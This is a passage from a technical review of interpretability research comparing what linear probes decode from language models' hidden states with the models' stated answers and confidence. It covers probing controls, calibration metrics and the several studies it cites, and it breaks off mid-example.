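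A second intervention has a similar problem. For 42 questions that the model got wrong, Ding and Zhang replaced the entire last-layer state with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. But the last-layer state already determines the next token, so copying it also copies the other question's answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had encoded the right answer to the original question. When they changed only the amount of v in the state, the answers barely changed.

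The random directions also provided a baseline for the probe's accuracy. Their accuracy was 55% to 66%, depending on the model, which is far below the probe's but somewhat above the 50% specified in Ding and Zhang's definition of "encode".

They acknowledge that, more seriously, the correct label partly coincides with the format of the question, so a probe could score well by recognising the format. To check this, they wrote six new sets of 24 questions that separate a direct cause from a shared cause, a mere correlation and misleading causal words. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got every question right, but so did the model. The better-controlled questions therefore support the claim that the model encodes causal direction, but they show no gap between what it encodes and what it states.

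Probe accuracy also depends on how the questions are worded. Ding and Zhang trained a separate probe on each of five phrasings of the original questions. Each probe was at least 96% accurate on its own phrasing, but average accuracy fell to 67% on the other four. They did not train a text-only classifier, so it is unclear how much of the probe's success on the original questions came from the wording.

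The models could also state the causal direction when the question took another form. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99% of the time when choosing between two arrows, one for each direction. The correct arrow was option A, so a tendency to choose A would have raised the score. But the model chose A less than 40% of the time when that option read "Yes" followed by the causal claim, which makes a simple preference for A an unlikely explanation. The gap seems to depend on the kind of question rather than on an inability to express the causal direction.

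### Correct answers behind wrong ones

A model may also give a wrong answer to a factual question while its hidden states favour the right one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct.

How well a probe detects whether an answer is correct depends heavily on which token it reads. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the correctness of the answer depends on "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe at the last token of the response had an AUC of 0.71, while one at the end of the exact answer reached 0.85. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) extends the idea to the question, where the key tokens are words such as "South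 Carolina" and "capital".

A probe that detects errors may only be detecting that the model is unsure, so it may not be able to pick out the right answer. To test whether it could, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once, but the probe scored "Blaenavon" highest.

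| Model and task | Model's top answer | Most common of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B base, trivia | 63% | 65% | 62% |

For the instruction-tuned models, the probe's choice was more accurate than the top answer, which comes from greedy decoding, but usually only a few points better than a majority vote. For the base version of Mistral-7B on trivia, the probe's choice was worse than both.

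Orgad and colleagues emphasise questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On trivia questions of this kind, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while the model's top answer was right 11% of the time. A majority vote scores zero on this group by definition. On questions that the model usually got right but sometimes missed, the probe was right 89% of the time and a majority vote 99%. These losses offset some of the probe's gains on the first group, which helps explain why its overall advantage is small.

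The probes also seem to learn something specific to each kind of task. When Orgad and colleagues applied a probe trained on one dataset to another, it rarely detected errors better than a measure based on the model's token scores. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is evidence against a single direction in the hidden states that marks truth on every subject.

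### A definition of hidden knowledge

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, since another phrasing or another sample might give a different one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead measure how well a model ranks many candidate answers. For a question with several right and wrong candidates, they define knowledge as

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

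K depends on where the scores come from. An internal score can use the hidden states, and here it comes from a linear probe applied after the model has processed the question with a candidate answer. External scores can use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three of these:

- the probability of producing the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities
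- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability of a verdict of "correct" when the prompt asks whether the answer is right

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher with the internal score than with any external score, by a statistically significant margin.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B scored candidate answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two candidates were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

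| Score | Top-ranked answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
| Probability of "correct" | Volvo Buses, tied with BMW Group | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected both. A perfect K therefore means that the probe can pick the right answers out of a list, though it may still misjudge each one separately.

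The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one. Training on all questions might have taught the probe to recognise whether the model knew a topic, rather than to distinguish between answers to the same question.

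The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 is a gap of 40%, or 20 percentage points.

These gaps are between the probe and token probabilities, so the gap between the probe and the model's words could be larger. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking the models to rate answers in words, but early results were so poor that they used token probabilities instead.

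For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added to the samples, the probe ranked it first for about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. Luck explains little of this for the questions about spouses, which averaged more than 200 different wrong answers each. But a classifier that sees only the text might also rank some answers well, for instance by matching a spouse's name to a person's nationality, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test one.

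Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the three models, the top answer was correct 21.2% of the time, and the probe's choice among 1,000 samples was correct 23.7% of the time. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so the main obstacle was often that the model never produced the correct answer.

### Comparing the results

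| Attribute | Study | Models | Probe | Model's own output | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a request requires | *Structured but Silent* | Four, 7–9B | 92.5–94.8% | 54.4–69.5% | 83.3–86.0% |
| The same, with misleading wording | *Structured but Silent* | Four, 7–9B | 58.2–62.3% | Not reported | 35.9–38.6% |
| Causal direction, against common sense | Ding and Zhang | Nine, 0.5–72B | 96.9–100% | 35.0–52.5% | Not tested |
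| Right answer among 30 samples, trivia | Orgad and colleagues | Two instruction-tuned, 7–8B | 71–73% | 63–69% | Not tested |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | Gekhman and colleagues | Three, 7–9B | K 40% higher on average | Best token-based score | Not tested |

Only the first row compares a probe, a self-report and a text-only classifier on the same items with the same measure. In the causal direction row, the probe and the model answer the same questions, so their scores can be compared directly, but without a text-only score it is unclear how much of the gap requires hidden states. In the trivia row, the model gives a single answer, while the probe had 30 to choose from. A majority vote, which scores 67% to 71%, is the fairer comparison and reduces the probe's advantage to between 2 and 4 points.

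Scores in different rows are not comparable, even when both are percentages, because the chance of guessing correctly differs between tasks. It is 12.5% for the eight classes of request and 50% for a yes-or-no causal question. For a trivia answer, it depends on how many different answers the model produced.

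## Why do models report near certainty when their hidden states show doubt?

When users ask a model how sure it is of an answer, the number it gives is often too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe on its hidden states gave estimates much closer to the actual success rate.

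Part of this gap is that models overstate their confidence across the board, which a simple correction can reduce. But experiments from 2026 suggest that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

### Four readouts for one answer

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) illustrates its method with the question of where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born. In the example, DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model trained to reason before answering, replies "Cambridge" with 80% confidence. Babbage was most likely born in London and went to Cambridge as a student. The paper gives no token probability or probe score for this question, so those two values in the table are invented.

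| Readout | Source of the number | Confidence in "Cambridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The model writes it after the answer | 80% |
| Agreement | Share of resampled answers with the same meaning | 5 of 7, or 71% |
| Token probability | Product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 60% (invented) |
| Probe | Classifier trained on earlier right and wrong answers | 35% (invented) |

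The model generates the stated percentage the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces the number to match a probability inside the model.

Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is. "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" therefore take probability from each other, although they mean the same thing. Resampling avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy then summarises how much the groups differ:

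H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Five answers for Cambridge and two for London give 0.86 bits. Full agreement would give 0, and an even split between two answers would give 1. Even full agreement is no guarantee of truth.

Only the probe learns from labels that mark earlier answers as right or wrong, which helps it to match the actual success rate.

The Brier score is one way to compare such numbers. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the wrong answer "Cambridge", the penalty is 0.64 for the stated 80% and 0.12 for the probe's 35%.

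Calibration error and AUC measure different things. A model that is right 37% of the time and always states 37% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUC is only 0.5. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one has a perfect AUC but may still be badly overconfident.

Much of the research on this subject goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as a measure of confidence. They also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. The title's claim therefore rests on token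 probabilities and trained predictors, not on percentages that a model writes out.

### How much better the probes are

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked five open models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, let them answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Kale also trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of each confidence prompt. The table shows the best probe's advantage over the model's stated confidence.

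| Domain | AUC, before answering | AUC, after answering | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The probes did better in every case but were far from reliable. After the models had answered, their average AUC was 0.76 on facts, 0.72 on logic and 0.67 on mathematics.

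The improvement in calibration is harder to interpret. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total, and kept the same balance in the training and test sets. The probes could learn the overall success rate from their training labels, while the models had no information about how the questions were selected. Learning that rate can by itself reduce a probe's calibration error, but it can't raise its AUC.

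Kale then trained another predictor on the hidden states from before the answer, this time to predict the after-answer probe's scores instead of right-or-wrong labels. On factual questions its AUC was 0.73, against 0.70 for the ordinary before-answer probe and 0.76 for the after-answer probe. The ordinary before-answer probe used the same hidden states, so it missed some of the information in them.

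Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with the models' stated confidence on questions about news events. The models read retrieved articles, reasoned in writing, and then gave an answer and a probability. The probes used hidden states from before the final answer.

| Model | Probe AUC | Stated AUC | Probe calibration error | Stated calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
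| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the model trained for forecasting, the stated numbers separated right from wrong forecasts as well as the probe did. The two differed only in calibration, and rescaling the stated numbers might have closed that gap without access to hidden states.

The two GLM models had no special training for the task, and their probes also had a higher AUC. Some of that advantage may come from the written reasoning, which can mention the answer or a probability before the probe's input ends. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the probe's lead in AUC was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, too small to rule out chance.

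Two more studies suggest that much of the problem is the numerical scale of the reported confidence. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models forecast football results and rated their overall confidence. The forecasts were right 50% of the time in the lowest confidence group and 73% in the highest, although the ratings were not calibrated probabilities. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with several confidence signals taken from a model's outputs. Before recalibration, the better probe had the lowest calibration error, 0.125, slightly below the best output signal's 0.130. After recalibration, the output signals generally had lower errors than the probes.

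### When the model computes its confidence

A model could work out its confidence when asked, or work it out while answering and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating.

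Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can reflect the question and answer but not the request for a rating, which comes later. If that hidden state already determines the rating, the model must have computed something like confidence before the request.

In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other questions. The model no longer had access to its answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer, leaving the rest of the disruption in place.

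Restoring the line break brought back part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after about layer 30. This order suggests the information is present at the line break before it reaches the colon. Restoring the token just after the line break had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break simply carries the content of the answer, from which the model could work out its confidence later. They took the hidden state at the line break from a question with a low confidence rating and put it into a question with a high one, leaving the second question and its answer unchanged. The rating fell, and the opposite swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which showed how much disruption any foreign state causes.

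Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how information reaches the colon. With a short prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. They conclude that the model retrieves a stored evaluation rather than computing a new one at the colon.

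The evidence for early storage is good, but the model may still do some of the evaluation later. In the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, so the information must have taken another route. More than a hundred instruction tokens lay between the two and could still attend to the question and answer, so blocking the colon alone doesn't rule out further evaluation at those tokens.

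Token probability explained only 8.4% of the variation in stated confidence, so the stored evaluation is more than a copy of it. Kumaran and colleagues describe the evaluation as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than token probability did, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Confidence as commitment

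In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked what the stored evaluation measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The model was told about this choice only after it had given its rating.

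Kumaran used the same rating to predict both outcomes and defined

decision–truth gap = AUC for abstention − AUC for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged +0.16. For token probability it was close to zero.

This gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures anything other than correctness. A model could have a single rough estimate of whether it is right, report that estimate, and abstain whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. Its report would then predict abstention perfectly, but correctness only as well as the estimate does.

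To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict neither abstention nor correctness. In four models that answered without reasoning, it still predicted abstention, with a median AUC of 0.64, but its median AUC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Token probability is an imperfect measure of the model's evidence for an answer, but if it had missed much of that evidence, the remainder should have predicted correctness better than chance.

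Kumaran then trained probes on Gemma 4 31B just after its answer. A probe predicting whether the model would later commit or abstain had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe predicting whether the answer was correct. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUCs were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about commitment appeared after the model had settled on an answer.

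The correctness probe scored 0.66, about the same as Kumaran got by combining two kinds of stated rating with token probability. So in this test, the probe found little information about correctness that the model's outputs, taken together, didn't already contain. The hidden states contained much more information about whether the model would stand by its answer.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran pushed Gemma 4's hidden states along the confidence direction, after removing the part it shared with token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing along the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained, so the decision to abstain seems to draw on both confidence and token probability.

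### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that push stated confidence up. The models answered a question and then rated their answer from 0 to 99. Just before the rating, the researchers measured a version of the logit margin:

margin = average score of high numbers − average score of low numbers

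The high numbers ranged from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. For questions that a model had got wrong, Zhao and colleagues replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured how much the margin changed. They selected cases in which the margin fell sharply, meaning the model had favoured its own wrong answer over the right one, and traced which components caused the difference.

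Most of the effect came from middle and late layers, especially their feed-forward networks (MLPs). Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the margin. Mostly the same components appeared across three sets of questions.

Other substitutions had a similar effect. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correct answer lowered the margin by 8.5 on average, a plausible wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.7. In these cases, the margin depended on whether the answer was the one the model had given, not on whether it was true.

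How the researchers chose the cases limits this conclusion. For some other questions, inserting the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and the ten most important components for those questions were entirely different. Some parts of the network may therefore respond to correctness even if the parts that inflate confidence do not.

Zhao and colleagues also weakened the ten most influential components while the models rated their answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error from 0.570 to as little as 0.020. But the adjustment that reached 0.020 had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a slightly weaker one (0.146), which had a calibration error of 0.063. With the stronger adjustment, the confidence ratings matched the average success rate better but distinguished less well between right and wrong answers.

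### The directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared what a model encodes about its accuracy with what it encodes about its stated confidence. They asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either to solve a problem or only to rate their chance of solving it. One probe predicted how often the model got a problem right in 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence.

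They measured how closely the probes' weight vectors, a and c, were aligned:

cosine = (a·c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing ten directions for each attribute gave angles close to those expected between random sets of directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes its chance of success but does not use it when stating its confidence.

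Two probes can have perpendicular weights even when the quantities they measure are related, because the probes can use different numbers in the hidden state that tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar instead compared the average states for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy. The cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model both to rate itself and to solve the problem.

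The paper calls this reversal "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. The combined prompt asked for the rating first, and the paper reports using hidden states from the end of the prompt throughout. If it did so here, the model had not yet written any reasoning, and the reversal came from being given both instructions at once rather than from working through the problem.

Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then adjusted the hidden states until the stated confidence matched that target. On competition mathematics, this cut Mistral-7B's calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.0 to 10.7. The method makes the model's report follow a probe, but doesn't show that the model can access the same information without it.

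### Whether reasoning first narrows the gap

Podolak and Verma had DeepSeek-R1-32B answer 270 questions with different amounts of reasoning. When the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The AUC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

Reasoning also raised accuracy, which complicates the comparison. The factual questions are a cleaner test because accuracy on them barely changed, from 51% without reasoning to 53% with about 200 tokens of it, while the AUC of stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten short answers without reasoning, had an AUC of 0.89.

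A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read only the written reasoning and estimated which answer DeepSeek would give. With the longest reasoning, the uncertainty in these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUC 0.84 versus 0.85). Podolak and Verma infer that DeepSeek has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives first. They didn't train a probe, so the hidden states may have contained the information earlier, but their results show that the report improves once the alternatives are in the text.

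Sarfati and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter forecaster's usual forecasts, made after reasoning, with forecasts it had to give immediately. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The articles in the prompt may already have supplied the main alternatives, leaving less for reasoning to uncover.

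Reasoning doesn't remove the link to commitment either. Kumaran found a median decision–truth gap of +0.16 in the four models that reasoned before answering and +0.13 in the four that did not.

### An unread signal or a different quantity

Miao and Ungar attribute the gap to the model's failure to read its own correctness signal, while Kumaran argues that the model reports a different quantity. Under either explanation, a probe could predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence does. If the model were only misreading the signal, removing evidence about correctness from its stated confidence should leave only noise. But Kumaran found that what remained predicted whether the model would abstain.

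That result favours the second explanation, at least for the models Kumaran tested. Zhao and colleagues' substitution experiments are consistent with it, since the components they found raised confidence in the model's own answer whether or not that answer was true. But the experiments didn't measure commitment, so a general tendency to produce high numbers would also fit their results.

There is also some evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness that models' stated confidence doesn't reflect. In Kale's tests, the probes raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.15, which rescaling the stated numbers could not have done. But Kale did not include token probabilities in that comparison, and Kumaran found that token probabilities can contain much of the same information. The hidden states may therefore add less unique information than Kale's results suggest.

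How to correct the reported confidence depends on which explanation is right. Rescaling all the numbers downward can fix average overconfidence, but it leaves their order unchanged. If they reflect how committed the model is to an answer, a wrong answer that it would stand by will still rank above a right answer that it would withhold. Changing that order requires further training or other information, such as a probe's score.

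## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

A model's numbers can be in the right order but the wrong size, which also explains much of the probe–report gap on yes-or-no questions. The model's token scores may be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but a misplaced threshold turns them all into the same answer. When Villuri and colleagues corrected this one threshold for Qwen3-0.6B, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The probe's accuracy was 90%, so the correction closed more than three quarters of the gap.

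Many comparisons favour the probe because it has more labelled examples to learn from or can pick up surface features of the text. The information the probe recovers may also play no part in producing the model's answer.

### More labels for the probe

Labelled examples teach a probe what the researcher means by an attribute, how common each label is, and which cues go with each label. A model answering a plain prompt has to infer all of this. For instance, *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which studies persuasion in conversations, trains its probes on roughly 100 examples per class and compares the probes with a model prompted without any examples.

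Liu, Casper and colleagues pointed out this imbalance in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) and roughly tested how much it matters. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on correct question–answer pairs and compared its answers with those of a probe on the original model. Before fine-tuning, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers on all three datasets. After fine-tuning, the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), but the model led by 6.9 points on SciQ (science exam questions) and 4.0 points on CREAK (true-or-false claims). Fine-tuning changes the model, though, so the test doesn't show that the original model could have given those answers.

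Extra labels don't always produce a gap. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes on 10,040 examples from science and mathematics exams, and the probes were only 0.2 points more accurate than the models. Labels help most when a dataset has a regularity that the probe can learn and the model doesn't already use.

### Cues in the text

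Such regularities can have little to do with the attribute under study. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions. A simple classifier had access to six features of each answer, including its number of negations, share of hedging words and length, but not to the question. It correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, where guessing gives 50%. The number of negations mattered most, because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it.

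In HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, the same features had an AUC of 0.973. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A probe trained on such data could learn to detect long answers, and its score would look like evidence that the model recognises falsehoods.

### Control tasks

A probe may also memorise labels instead of recovering something the hidden states represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one tag at random and keeps it wherever it appears.

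| Word in context | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They **run** every day | Verb | Adjective |
| We went for a **run** | Noun | Adjective |
| The **cat** slept | Noun | Verb |

The control tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

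A linear probe trained on hidden states from ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

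Later researchers disputed what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs, but the control task gives each word a single tag, so the best model for it only memorises which tag goes with which word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task and would therefore count as unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control with a measure of how compactly a probe can describe the labels, which penalises probes that need a complicated rule or a lot of data.

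The original control also needs units that recur, as words do. If each of 1,200 logical conclusions had its own random label, a probe could learn nothing in training that would help it label new conclusions. Researchers therefore adapt the control to the shortcuts their data allow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will help the model when it answers directly. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had an AUC 0.28 higher on average than probes trained on the shuffled labels.

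### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general answer to the question of how powerful a probe should be. It defines information relative to an observer with limited methods. In the paper's example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original text according to standard information theory, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decode it, but a practical observer can learn almost nothing from it.

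Let V be the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where each H is the smallest average penalty, −log p(correct label), that any predictor in V can achieve, first without seeing X and then with it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

The result depends on V. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a conclusion is valid when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can do better than answering 0.5 every time. The average penalty for that answer is 1 bit, the same as without the hidden state, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose a later layer adds a third number, the product ab. The sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 for valid conclusions and 0 for the others, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly and the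 usable information is 1 bit.

By this definition, processing can add information about Y, which it can never do in standard information theory. This helps explain what probes find in language models. The text of a logic problem fully determines whether the conclusion is valid, but a linear probe can recover the answer only after the model's layers have processed the text. A more powerful probe could compute the product ab itself, and a researcher might then credit the model with the probe's work. The size of a probe–report gap therefore depends on the kind of probe, and a linear probe overstates the model's own computation less.

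### Information that the model does not use

Even a linear probe may recover information that has no effect on the answer. Suppose a final hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the model computes its logit margin as 3h₁. If h₂ is 1 for every valid conclusion and 0 for every invalid one, a probe on h₂ is always right. But changing h₂ doesn't change the answer, because the margin depends only on h₁.

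At an earlier layer, it is harder to tell whether h₂ affects the answer, because later layers might combine it with h₁. To find out, a researcher has to change h₂ and see whether the answer changes. Villuri and colleagues did not do this, so their probes show what can be decoded from the model but not whether the model uses it.

### Two studies from 2023

Liu and colleagues asked what it means when a model's answer and a probe disagree. In one of their examples, a model gives a probability of 0.70 to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe favours "no". Some researchers had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues distinguished three ways in which the probe could come out ahead:

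- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others, with more questions in the probe's group.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues use the word for consistency with earlier work and don't claim that the model intends to deceive.

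The models' answers come from comparing the probabilities of the two options. The table gives accuracy for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The last row uses a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Combining the model and the probe helped most on SciQ, so each had information that the other lacked. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe made many errors there too.

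The gap was also largest on CREAK, where the model's accuracy was close to 50%, the same as if it had given every claim the same answer. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each test and thought a better one might change the CREAK results substantially. They did not check whether GPT-J gave true claims higher scores than false ones, so a misplaced threshold could account for part of that gap.

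Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found a similar gap without training a probe. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to report on its own predictions.

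Across six models and four kinds of task, the direct comparison nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Since the direct comparison uses no labels, unequal supervision can't explain its advantage.

Some of the gap may come from the threshold between answering Yes and No. When Hu and Levy asked whether a single sentence was good English, the model had to favour Yes for good sentences and No for bad ones, so a general preference for Yes would lead to wrong answers on bad sentences. When they showed a good and a bad sentence together and asked which was better, that preference no longer mattered, and accuracy rose for every model that had been doing better than chance. They gave the models no worked examples in these tests, and acknowledged that examples might have improved the answers.

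### How a shifted threshold erases a good ranking

Villuri and colleagues measured this effect directly with a logic test that has exact labels and allows only YES or NO, so the style of a written answer can't reveal whether it is right. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, although its logit margin had an AUC of 0.887.

Ten invented margins, five for valid conclusions and five for invalid ones, show how a good ranking can coexist with useless answers.

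| | Margins (YES score minus NO score) |
|---|---|
| Valid | 4.0, 3.7, 3.4, 3.1, 2.6 |
| Invalid | 3.2, 2.7, 2.5, 2.3, 2.0 |

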